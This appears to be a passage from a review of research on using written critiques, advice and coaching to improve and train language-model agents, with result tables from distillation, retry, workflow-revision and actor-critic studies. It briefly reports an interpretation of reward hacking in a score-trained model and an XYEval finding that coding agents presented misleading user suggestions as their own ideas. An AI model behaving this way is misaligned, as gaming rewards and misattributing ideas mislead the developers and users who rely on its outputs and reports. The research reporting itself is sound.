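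| Feedback on a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection | 14 | 8 |
| Location and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same plus valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same plus valid commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

The valid commands made most of the difference, and their format hardly mattered. The location added little, but that comparison is weak because the plain rejection already gave the number of the failed command. The list of valid commands was also close to a corrected action, since it had at most 12 entries and, in the spork game, included the winning move. A coach couldn't give a complete list like this for a task such as preparing a table, which can be done in too many sensible ways.

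Pointing out an error can even backfire. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models after one of their tool requests had failed. With the failed request and its error message in the transcript, all six became more likely to write the same request again. They repeated it word for word on 19% of the test items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed request in the transcript, and the error message did little to offset it. A coach that quotes the faulty line adds another copy of it to the text the agent reads, which may add to the effect.

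A critique also explains the grade, which usually helps. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, the model received either the message "The answer is wrong!" or comments from GPT-4.1 mini, which had seen the correct answer but could not reveal it. On competition maths, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73% with the comments and 47% with the bare message. That test has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to eight.

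Even so, no model did as well as it could have by using all the correct feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong, so they didn't fully use even simple right-or-wrong feedback. Newer models may do better. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also uses critiques in training. The model revises its answer after reading a critique, then is trained to do as well on its first attempt.

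An agent can run a corrected action immediately, and a training program can use it as an example to imitate. Somebody has to write the correction, though, because tool results record what an action led to, as *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) notes, but not what the agent should have done. A correction can also lead the agent to adopt the coach's mistake or abandon an approach that was working.

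Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the risk that help makes a run worse. They took 1,864 runs, inserted help after each step in turn, and let the agent continue to the end. The help was one of four kinds: the agent's own reflection, a critique with a corrected action, an action by a stronger model, or guidance based on failures in other tasks. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, every kind lowered the average score of runs that would have succeeded without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average fell by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for another. Some loss was unavoidable, because rerunning an agent sometimes changes the result and a perfect score can only fall.

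The same experiment shows a limit of feedback that locates errors. In failed runs that help could rescue, a judge placed the first error in the last third of the run, but help worked best in the middle. Perhaps the agent had by the middle committed to an approach that made the later error likely.

Only transferable advice is meant for tasks that the coach hasn't seen. Whether it works depends on what the tasks have in common. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, Qwen3-1.7B solved 64.4% of maths problems without advice and 49.9% with advice drawn from other problems. The larger Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, from 77.2% to 78.0%. Advice did transfer in text games with hidden rules, where what an agent learns on one map also holds on the next, but the coaches in those games had been trained to give such advice.

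Advice can also sound general when it isn't. One published sample is about a game in which the player crosses a 3×3 grid with two holes. The advice is to go down once, right twice and down again to avoid the obstacles. On the map in another published sample, that route leads into a hole.

### How much a number leaves out

Ye and colleagues argue that a score discards most of the judge's assessment. They measure the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, so it can carry at most

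log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

Advice consists of tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000, so 1,024 tokens can carry at most

1,024 × log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17,600 bits.

These figures are capacities, and Ye and colleagues stress that they don't measure how much useful information the advice contains. The second figure counts every possible string of 1,024 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A real text can carry very little information. For example, one type of critique in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) consists of the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect", which carries at most one bit if the only alternative is "correct". *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) makes the general point that text helps a learner only if it contains information about which actions are better.

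The coach's advice in the experiments ranges from generic to specific enough for a model to act on. After one answer to a factual question, the coach advised accuracy, clarity and checking the figures, which would suit almost any factual question. After a disclaimer for a mental wellness app, it advised following each statement of what the app doesn't offer with directions to where the user can find it.

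Scores also usually carry less information than their scale allows. If a judge gives only 8s and 9s, in equal numbers, each score carries one bit.

The argument is most convincing when scores tie, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal scores, even if some answers come out clearly better in the judge's analysis. A finer scale would break some ties, but the scores still wouldn't show the model what to change.

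### How a teacher passes the advice on

Advice is text, so a training program can't use it as a reward. Ye and colleagues use distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before training, and the only difference at the start is that the teacher has read the advice. For each request, training goes through these steps:

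1. The student writes an answer without any advice.
2. The coach reads the request, the answer and the rubric, and writes advice for similar tasks.
3. The program puts the advice and the request in the teacher's prompt.
4. The teacher goes through the student's answer one token at a time. At each point it calculates how probable every possible next token would be, but it doesn't write an answer of its own.
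5. The program shifts the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The program measures the mismatch at each point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

mismatch = sum over possible tokens of student's probability × ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

Suppose that the student is writing a travel guide and has got as far as "The market is". To keep the sum short, assume that only two words can follow. The student gives "amazing" a probability of 0.8 and "noisy" 0.2. The teacher has read advice to replace general praise with specific descriptions, so it gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The mismatch is

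0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 0.78 − 0.25 = 0.53,

and the update makes "amazing" less probable. When the two models agree, the mismatch is zero. MAPPA uses the same measure to hold an agent close to its original self. In distillation, the original has read the advice, so staying close to it means behaving as if the advice were in the prompt. After training, the student needs neither the coach nor the advice.

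The teacher comments on the student's own text because those are the situations that the student gets into. The older method has the teacher write answers for the student to copy. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, compared the two on text games of up to five turns, using the advice that had worked best in a trial. The table gives the percentage of 128 test games that the model won:

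| | Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Sokoban, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Advice in the prompt | 31.4 | 48.4 |
| Trained on the teacher's answers | 35.2 | 51.6 |
| Trained on the student's own answers | 38.3 | 53.9 |

Both kinds of training moved the benefit of the advice into the model's weights. Their results differ by only three or four games, which could be luck.

Distillation has its own weakness, because the student copies every change in the teacher. A teacher with a list of rules in its prompt might become more formal, even if no rule requires it. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that teachers pass on preferences that didn't come from the feedback, while the student leaves much of the guidance unused.

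### The same assessment as a score and as advice

To compare scores with advice, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on 7,500 real requests from chatbot users. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each request. The feedback model, either GPT-4o or an untrained copy of the student, analysed each answer against the rubric and scored it from 1 to 10. In one condition, GRPO used the score as a reward. In the other, the prompt also asked for advice, and distillation used only the advice.

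The WildChat test uses 250 held-out requests of the same kind as the training requests, while the other tests are new to the models. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure the percentage of answers that win against GPT-4-Turbo's. WildBench gives a preference score from −100 to 100, and the creative writing test gives a score out of 100.

| Student and feedback model | Trained on | WildChat | AlpacaEval | WildBench | ArenaHard | Creative writing |
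|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 78.1 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, own copy | Score | 79.2 | 37.3 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 74.3 |
| | Advice | 80.0 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o | Score | 80.4 | 38.2 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 74.4 |
| | Advice | 80.7 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Nothing | 75.7 | 43.6 | 39.0 | 21.8 | 78.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, own copy | Score | 76.0 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |
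| | Advice | 77.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 26.2 | 78.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GPT-4o | Score | 76.8 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 77.8 |
| | Advice | 78.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 25.1 | 78.0 |

Advice did better than the score in 18 of the 20 comparisons and tied in one. The score did better, by 38.2% to 37.4%, on AlpacaEval when GPT-4o gave feedback to Qwen3-8B. When GPT-4o gave feedback to OLMo-3-7B, both methods left the model slightly worse at creative writing than before training.

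Many of the gaps are small. On WildChat, advice led by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Each figure is also an average over the three best checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. Training ran for about 88 updates with a checkpoint after every tenth, so there were about eight to choose from. Averaging only the best ones favours a method whose results fluctuate more. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary between repeated training runs. Still, advice led on AlpacaEval and WildBench by 3.8 to 5.9 points in all four comparisons with OLMo-3-7B, which is unlikely to be luck.

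### Raw critiques and bare rubrics

The coach's advice is a summary of its analysis, so it would be simpler to show the teacher the analysis itself. Ye and colleagues tried this and two other alternatives with smaller models, using Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B as the coach. IFEval tests how well a model follows precise formatting instructions, which the training didn't cover.

| What the teacher read | WildChat | IFEval |
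|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| No teacher: score used as reward | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| The full critique, with the score | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| The rubric alone | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| One of ten fixed choices, such as "improve factual accuracy" | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| Transferable advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

Advice was best on both tests, but on WildChat it beat the bare rubric, which needs no coach, by only half a point. The bare rubric may do well because GPT-4o graded the test answers by rubrics of the same kind, so a teacher that reads the rubric has criteria similar to those used in grading.

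The advantage is clearer on IFEval, where critiques and rubrics made the student worse. Ye and colleagues think a teacher with an evaluation in its prompt starts to write like an evaluator instead of doing the task, and the student copies this. When they put the student's answer in the teacher's prompt along with the critique, training broke down within a few steps.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same problem in programming. The teacher is the student model itself after it has read feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. With both kinds of feedback, the trained student solved 48.3% of the problems, but this fell to 44.5% when the teacher also saw the failed attempt. The teacher then stayed too close to that attempt. When asked to solve the problem again, it got the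 same test result 30% of the time, compared with 10% when it hadn't seen the attempt.

The results in the table fit the capacity argument poorly. A rubric contains no information about the student's answer, yet it did slightly better than the score. A full critique can carry thousands of times more information than a score but did only 0.2 points better. A choice among ten directives has the same capacity as the score and did worse. The teacher's response to the text seems to matter more than the text's capacity.

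### Overfitting to the reward

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either scores or advice from a copy of itself, then tested both versions on 1,000 of the training requests. The version trained on scores improved more on these requests than the version trained on advice, but it did worse on WildChat, AlpacaEval and WildBench. Ye and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking.

Part of that explanation is doubtful. If GPT-4o graded the training requests, as it did the test requests, then tricks that work only on Qwen3-8B, the judge used in training, would not have raised the scores. Overfitting, where a model learns things that are useful only for the requests it trained on, would explain the result just as well. In either case, the training score was a poor guide to performance on new requests, so a developer should keep some tasks out of training.

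Advice also did less damage to other skills than scores did. Qwen3-8B's IFEval accuracy fell from 83.5% to 81.3% with scores and to 83.1% with advice. But this advantage depended on keeping the teacher frozen. Replacing the teacher with the latest student after each pass through the data raised the WildChat score from 80.0 to 80.7 but lowered IFEval accuracy to 74.9%. Mixing in general requests, for which the original model served as the teacher without any advice, raised IFEval accuracy to 79.9%.

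### From chat answers to agent runs

These comparisons between scores and advice used single chat answers, so no student called a tool or read a result, and no coach had to work out which of many actions had caused a failure. An agent's coach could also score every action, which would be a stronger alternative to advice than one score for a whole answer.

GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, graded the tests, and in half the pairings also supplied the scores or the advice. This matters more for the size of the gains over the untrained model than for the comparison between scores and advice, since both had the same help. Ye and colleagues report the same trends with a stronger evaluator but give no figures.

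The comparison also changes both the kind of feedback and how finely it is applied. A score rewards the whole answer, while distillation gives the student a target at every token, so the advantage could come from the finer targets rather than the written feedback. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's token-level ratings into one number per answer in their programming experiments. This did worse than separate ratings for each token but still beat GRPO, so both the written feedback and the finer targets seem to help.

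The results on tool use are less encouraging. The task was to turn a request into the right tool call, and the teacher read successful attempts instead of written comments. After five hours of training, distillation scored 68.5% to GRPO's 67.7% with Qwen3-8B, but 62.1% to GRPO's 65.0% with Olmo3-7B.

Weak models also gain less, because a teacher that can't use the feedback can teach little. In one series, distillation did worse than GRPO with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) combines scores and text by drawing both evaluations and directions from an agent's interactions and using them in one update. Hübotter and colleagues tested a mixture that gave GRPO 90% of the weight and distillation 10%. It clearly beat distillation alone with the small Qwen3-0.6B, but did slightly worse than distillation alone with Qwen3-8B.

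## Improving an agent with written feedback

The simplest way to use a critique is to show it to the agent and let it try again. Reflexion and Self-Refine, two methods from 2023, established this approach. In both, a model critiques its own attempt and then makes another. Developers can also use critiques to revise the agent's instructions or workflow, to train the agent, or to train the model that writes the critiques.

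These methods usually give the agent more attempts as well as more information. Suppose that an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries. Its chance of solving the task at least once in three attempts is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

A fair test of written critiques compares an agent that reads a critique after each failure with one that gets the same number of retries but no critiques. If both succeed 66% of the time, the critiques have added nothing.

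### Retrying with and without a critique

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran this comparison with small code models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. The models wrote short Python functions for 378 tasks. After a failure, they had up to eight more attempts and stopped as soon as a program passed the tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| What the model saw before each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
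|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Only the original task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, the test output seems to add 12.2 points compared with no retries, but it lowers the score by 6.1 points compared with fresh retries. It made no detectable difference compared with the bare notice. The written diagnosis came closest to helping, but its 0.8-point lead with the 7B model could be luck, and it used 2.5 times as many tokens as fresh retries.

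Verma thinks the failed program acts as an anchor. Models that saw it wrote almost the same program again in 33% to 68% of their retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started fresh. This fits a control in *Feedback That Backfires*, where replacing an agent's own failed tool request with a different failed request removed most of the agent's tendency to repeat the original.

Across six model configurations, the penalty for seeing the failed program was larger when the model's first attempts were worse, with a correlation of 0.96. This is partly because a weaker model fails more tasks at first, so its score depends more on the retries. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B lost 13.8 points and the 3B Qwen model lost 6.9, but both losses were about 17% of the tasks each model had failed at first. For the 7B model, the loss was only about 7% of those tasks, so the penalty may still be smaller for stronger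 models.

These models are far weaker than those in current coding agents, and they diagnosed their own failures. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) also tested small code models. Giving the models facts from running the failed program worked better than giving them the program alone, but only as well as fresh retries.

Comments from a better model can be worth more. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, had 13 open-weight models act as both students and teachers. A student had up to ten attempts at each problem. The table shows how many percentage points it gained over its first attempt, averaged over students:

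| Test | Retries without comments | Student's own comments | Best teacher's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying without comments produced about half the gain that students made with the best teacher. The other half probably overstates what comments add, because the researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. The students who retried without comments could also see their previous attempt, which may have made their retries worse than fresh attempts. On the programming tasks and grid puzzles, the teacher had information from a checker, so some of the benefit may come from that information rather than the teacher's analysis.

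The student's improvement doesn't seem to come mostly from teachers revealing the solution. In an audit of the maths and language puzzles with one student model, at most 5% of teachers' comments gave the solution away.

Gains depended much more on the student (the model receiving feedback) than on the teacher (the model writing it). Differences between students accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, depending on the test, and differences between teachers for 1% to 12%. If an agent ignores good critiques, its developer may therefore improve results more by changing the agent than by using a better teacher.

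Varying the quality of the critique is another way to control for the extra attempt. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares one round of repair guided by a "blind" judge with one guided by an informed judge. On IFEval, the test of precise formatting instructions, answers met 70% of the constraints after the blind judge's feedback and 88% after the informed judge's. Both conditions had one repair, so an extra attempt can't explain the 18-point gap. On school maths the figures were 85% and 86%, so the better-informed critique hardly helped.

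### Revising the workflow

A critique can also lead to a lasting change in how a group of agents works. Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mimosa Framework*, built a system that designs a team of agents for each scientific computing task and then revises the team. It works as follows:

1. A model called the orchestrator writes a workflow, which specifies the agents, their prompts, their tools and who passes results to whom.
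2. The agents carry out the task by writing and running code.
3. A judge scores the run from 0 to 1 on four criteria: whether it met the goal, how well the agents worked together, the quality of the output, and whether the answer is plausible. It cites evidence for each score, such as an entry in an error log.
4. The orchestrator reads the scores and the evidence, then makes one change. It can rewrite an agent's prompt, add or remove an agent, or redirect the flow of information.
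5. The agents run the new workflow. The system keeps the change only if the average of the four scores has gone up.

The last two steps repeat until a workflow scores above 0.9 or the system reaches its limit of ten iterations. For example, if the judge reports that an agent crashed because it never received a file, the orchestrator could add a connection from the agent that makes the file.

The researchers tested this on the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, which come from published research in fields such as bioinformatics and chemistry. Claude Opus 4.5 was both orchestrator and judge, but the benchmark's own programs determined the reported success rates by comparing the output with known results.

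| Model running the agents | One agent | First workflow | After revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.2% ($0.05 per task) | 32.4% ($0.38) | 43.1% ($1.70) |
| GPT-4o | 3.8% ($0.56) | 18.6% ($1.00) | 21.6% ($3.50) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8% ($1.46) | 31.3% ($2.20) | 30.3% ($7.80) |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the revised workflows solved eleven more tasks than the first workflow. They solved three more with GPT-4o and one fewer with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each result comes from a single run of the benchmark, so only the DeepSeek gain is large enough to take seriously. The revised workflows solved five more tasks than a single DeepSeek agent, but cost 34 times as much.

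The large gains from using several agents instead of one are hard to interpret because the agents had to install their own software. In earlier tests on this benchmark, the software was already installed, and GPT-4o scored 22.6%, slightly more than it did here with revised workflows.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of the extra attempts. With revisions, the system runs up to ten workflows and keeps the one the judge scored highest. Legrand and colleagues didn't compare this with generating ten workflows independently and having the same judge pick the best. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the $1.70 could also have paid for 34 runs of the single agent. They could test the effect of the written evidence by giving the orchestrator only the average score and checking whether its revisions get worse.

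The judge's scores rose on average through the first eight iterations and dropped at the tenth. This is weak evidence that the workflows improved, because the orchestrator was revising them to raise that judge's scores. Legrand and colleagues haven't measured how closely the scores track real success, and scores can rise when the success rate doesn't. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the revisions slightly lowered the success rate.

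### Training an agent towards its revised actions

Changing an agent's weights can remove its need for a critique on every task. Two methods from earlier sections do this. SkillCoach filters training runs by their rubric scores, and distillation teaches a student to act as if it had read the advice. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent on actions it has revised after a critique.

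In reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how well each one will turn out. The estimate is usually a number. Here the critic writes a short prediction and says how the action could be better. One model plays both parts with different prompts, and training goes through these steps:

1. The agent takes an action, and the environment responds.
2. The critic reads the situation and the action, but not the response. It predicts how the rest of the run will go and judges whether the action was the best one available.
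3. A slowly updated copy of the model writes the same kind of assessment after reading the response. It has to guess less, because it knows what happened next.
4. The program shifts the critic's weights towards the copy's assessment, so that the critic learns to foresee what the copy was told.
5. The agent reads the critic's assessment and writes a revised action.
6. The program makes the revised action more probable in the original situation, where the agent sees no critique.

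The fourth step lets the critic learn about distant consequences without reading whole runs. At the end of a run, the copy can determine whether the agent succeeded, and the critic learns to predict that outcome from one action earlier. Later updates train the critic to predict it from progressively earlier actions.

In one example from τ-bench, the customer service test, a customer wants to make two exchanges, but the shop allows only one modification per order. When the agent is about to submit the first exchange, the critic predicts that the second will then fail. The revised action is to ask whether the customer wants to change anything else.

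The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a 32-billion-parameter one, QwQ-32B. They compared their method with GRPO and with PPO, a common training method whose critic outputs numbers. Two other comparisons replaced part of the new method. In one, the agent read four other runs instead of a critique before revising its action. In the other, the agent proposed several actions and training used the one that the critic rated best. The table shows percentage success, averaged over three training runs:

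| Test and model | PPO | GRPO | Other runs, no critique | Critic picks an action | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, 7B | 17.2 | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.2 | 26.0 |
| Shop, 7B | 31 | 32 | 24 | 29 | 42 |
| Airline, 7B | 14 | 11 | 14 | 19 | 22 |
| Twenty Questions, 32B | 24.0 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| Shop, 32B | 52 | 49 | 35 | 51 | 56 |
| Airline, 32B | 41 | 39 | 29 | 36 | 43 |

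The full method did best in every row, though sometimes by a small margin. Hong and colleagues report a 30% improvement over standard reinforcement learning on Twenty Questions and the shop tasks. The smaller model improved by about that much, but the larger model's success rate on the shop tasks was only 8% higher than with PPO, in relative terms. On competition maths, where the agent takes a single action and the critic has no later steps to predict, the larger model did slightly worse with the full method than with PPO.

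A version that took half of its training data from older runs did about as well with half as many new runs, which is useful when each run is slow or expensive.

Each agent had one attempt per task in the tests, so retries can't explain these results. But during training, revision gives the agent a second chance at each action. The comparison where the critic picks an action is a useful control because it also gives the agent more than one chance. Revising beat picking in all six rows, by between 0.7 and 13 points. There is no comparison in which the agent revises its action without reading a critique, which would show how much the critique itself contributes.

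To test the critic's predictions on the shop tasks, the researchers had another model turn each critique into a probability of success and compared it with the actual result. The trained critic explained only 33% of the variation in results, up from 18% before training. A critic trained to output numbers explained 41%, so the written critiques were somewhat less accurate as predictions, but the agent could also learn from them what to change.

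### Training on comments without a numeric reward

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, skip the revision. They teach a model which kinds of answer receive which kinds of comment, and then ask it for an answer that would receive praise. The first stage uses a fixed set of answers:

1. The untrained model writes eight answers to each problem. The program drops problems where all eight are right or all are wrong, and keeps one right and one wrong answer to each of the rest.
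2. GPT-5-nano writes a comment on each answer.
3. The program puts the comment in front of the problem and trains the model to write the answer that earned it.

The wrong answers are useful here because they come with unfavourable comments. The model learns to write a muddled answer when the prompt starts with "unclear and disorganized", and a better one when it starts with praise. In symbols, it learns

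P(answer | problem, comment) ∝ P(answer | problem) × P(comment | problem, answer).

Suppose that the model solves a problem 40% of the time, and that GPT-5-nano praises 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Among the praised answers, the share of right ones is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%.

A model that had learned this relationship perfectly would be right 86% of the time when its prompt began with praise.

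In the second stage, the model writes new answers with praise in the prompt. GPT-5-nano comments on each answer, and the program trains the model on the answer paired with its new comment. If an answer is bad, the model learns to associate it with criticism instead of the praise in the prompt.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with two methods that use numbers or right-or-wrong labels. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on correct answers. GRPO used scores from GPT-5-nano, which wrote them together with the comments. The figures are average percentages over five maths tests and three tests of general reasoning:

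| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Training on comments worked about as well as training on scores, since leads of 0.3 points are too small to show a real difference. The maths result depends on the batch settings. With the default settings, the model trained on comments reached only 35.3%. The researchers compared the settings on the same maths tests.

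The method also uses some numbers. The program checks which answers are correct when it selects the first batch, and it uses GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments count as praise.

The model learned to respond to the comments. On one maths test, it got 68.5% right when the prompt began with praise and 17.1% when it began with harsh criticism. After a comment that mentioned superfluous code, 74% of its answers contained code, compared with 23% after praise. However, these tests don't show that detailed comments work better than a label. Luo and colleagues found that comments in the style of a professional reviewer beat casual ones by 2.5 points, but they didn't try replacing every comment with the word "right" or "wrong".

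When the praise included words such as "concise", the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers had to filter out comments about length.

As with the actor-critic method, the model answers each test problem only once. But these are reasoning problems that take a single answer. The researchers suggest extending the method to several turns, where it would again be hard to tell which action led to a comment on the whole run.

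### Training the coach

*Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* leaves the agent alone and trains the coach to write notes that help it. The coach and the agent start as copies of the same model. For each maths problem or game:

1. The agent makes an attempt.
2. The coach reads the attempt and writes eight alternative sets of notes.
3. The agent tries again once with each set.
4. Each set earns a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.
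5. GRPO compares the eight rewards and shifts the coach's weights towards the notes that worked.

All eight rewards come from second attempts at the same problem, so any general benefit of trying again doesn't affect the comparison. The agent tries each set of notes only once, so luck can still affect which set gets the higher reward.

The table shows the agent's success rate, in percent, on its second attempt. In self-refinement, the agent reads the record of its first attempt instead of a coach's notes.

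| Task and model | First attempt | Self-refinement | Untrained coach | Trained coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 1.7B | 7.4 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 65.4 |
| Sokoban, 4B | 3.8 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 23.6 |
| Maths, 1.7B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Maths, 4B | 67.7 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 |
| Maths, 8B | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

The trained coach did best on every task. In the games, it beat self-refinement by 13 to 29 points. In maths, the coach produced most of the gain before it was trained, and training added only 1.0 to 4.2 points.

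The researchers didn't test fresh retries, but their scoring partly makes up for this. They counted only the second attempt, whether or not the first had succeeded. A fresh second attempt would do as well as the first on average, so luck alone can't have raised the Frozen Lake score from 7.4% to 65.4%.

Extra thinking is a more serious alternative explanation. In maths, the researchers doubled the length limit for a single answer. The smallest model then scored 67.9%, about the same as with one round of coaching, and the 4B model scored 77.0%, slightly less than with coaching. Ten attempts with updated notes raised the two models to 71.0% and 82.6%, but the paper doesn't compare this with a majority vote over ten fresh answers.

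In the games, the coach could write up to 8,192 tokens, while the agent had 1,024 per turn for at most five turns. A published set of notes for Frozen Lake lists the position of every obstacle and gives the complete winning route, so the coach may have learned partly to solve the map itself and pass on the answer. The untrained coach had the same token limit and did much worse, so the limit alone wasn't enough. Removing routes from the game notes and candidate answers from the maths notes would show how much of the benefit comes from explaining the mistake.

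Coaching skill transferred only slightly to new kinds of task. A coach trained on maths raised success on the 2026 AIME contest by 1.5 to 1.8 points compared with an untrained coach. It raised success from 23.4% to 26.3% on Frozen Lake and from 7.6% to 9.4% on Sokoban. In both games, the agent would still have done better by reading its own first attempt.

A second version of the training rewards the coach for notes that help on other problems. In text games, it produced the transferable advice described earlier. In maths, it hardly changed how well notes transferred. With notes from a different problem, the 4B model solved 62.5% of problems before the coach's training and 63.7% after it, compared with 71.0% without any notes.

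The size of the coach made little difference. With the 4B model as the agent, trained coaches with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters gave similar results. This agrees with the student-teacher experiments, where the results depended most on the model that received the comments.

### When the critique is wrong

A wrong critique does the most damage when it leads an agent to abandon work that was right. Suppose that an agent solves 60% of its tasks, and that critiques lead it to repair 30% of its failures but spoil 20% of its successes. Its new success rate is

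0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%,

so all the repairs have gained nothing. If a reliable test had stopped the agent from changing its correct answers, the rate would have risen to 72%.

The experiments on code retries and on students and teachers had a test for correct answers and stopped once an answer passed, so a wrong critique could waste an attempt but never spoil a correct answer. An agent that writes a market report usually has no such test, so a wrong critique can make its work worse. In maths, self-refinement, in which a model rereads its own work, lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy from 61.4% to 54.3%.

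Agents can also adopt bad advice. *XYEval* (2026) gave coding agents misleading suggestions from users and found signs that the agents later presented these suggestions as their own ideas. This is only indirect evidence about critiques, because an agent may treat a judge's critique with more suspicion than a user's request. If the same thing happens with critiques, a judge that reads only the next attempt could attribute a mistake to the agent when an earlier critique caused it.

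Mimosa has some protection because it discards changes that lower the judge's score. But the same judge wrote the critique, and without a known answer it can only score how plausible the result looks. The search ends when a result scores above 0.9, so a plausible but wrong result can end it.

Training on a wrong critique can teach the agent a bad habit. The actor-critic method trains the agent on a revised action that is untested. The proof that the method finds the best behaviour assumes that revisions are never worse than the original actions. In practice, a revision may be worse, and the critic can correct the error only after the agent has taken the bad action in later runs and the consequences have appeared.

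Training on comments is vulnerable to undeserved praise. In the earlier example, the reviewer praised 10% of the wrong answers, and 86% of the praised answers were right. If it praised 40% of the wrong answers, that share would fall to

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 60%.

Asking for a praised answer would then help much less, even though the model had learned exactly what the comments taught it.

Learning to Coach has the most direct safeguard, because it rewards a note only if the agent then succeeds. A note with a false explanation can still be rewarded if the agent ignores it or succeeds for another reason, so a person who reads the notes to find out what went wrong would still have to check them.
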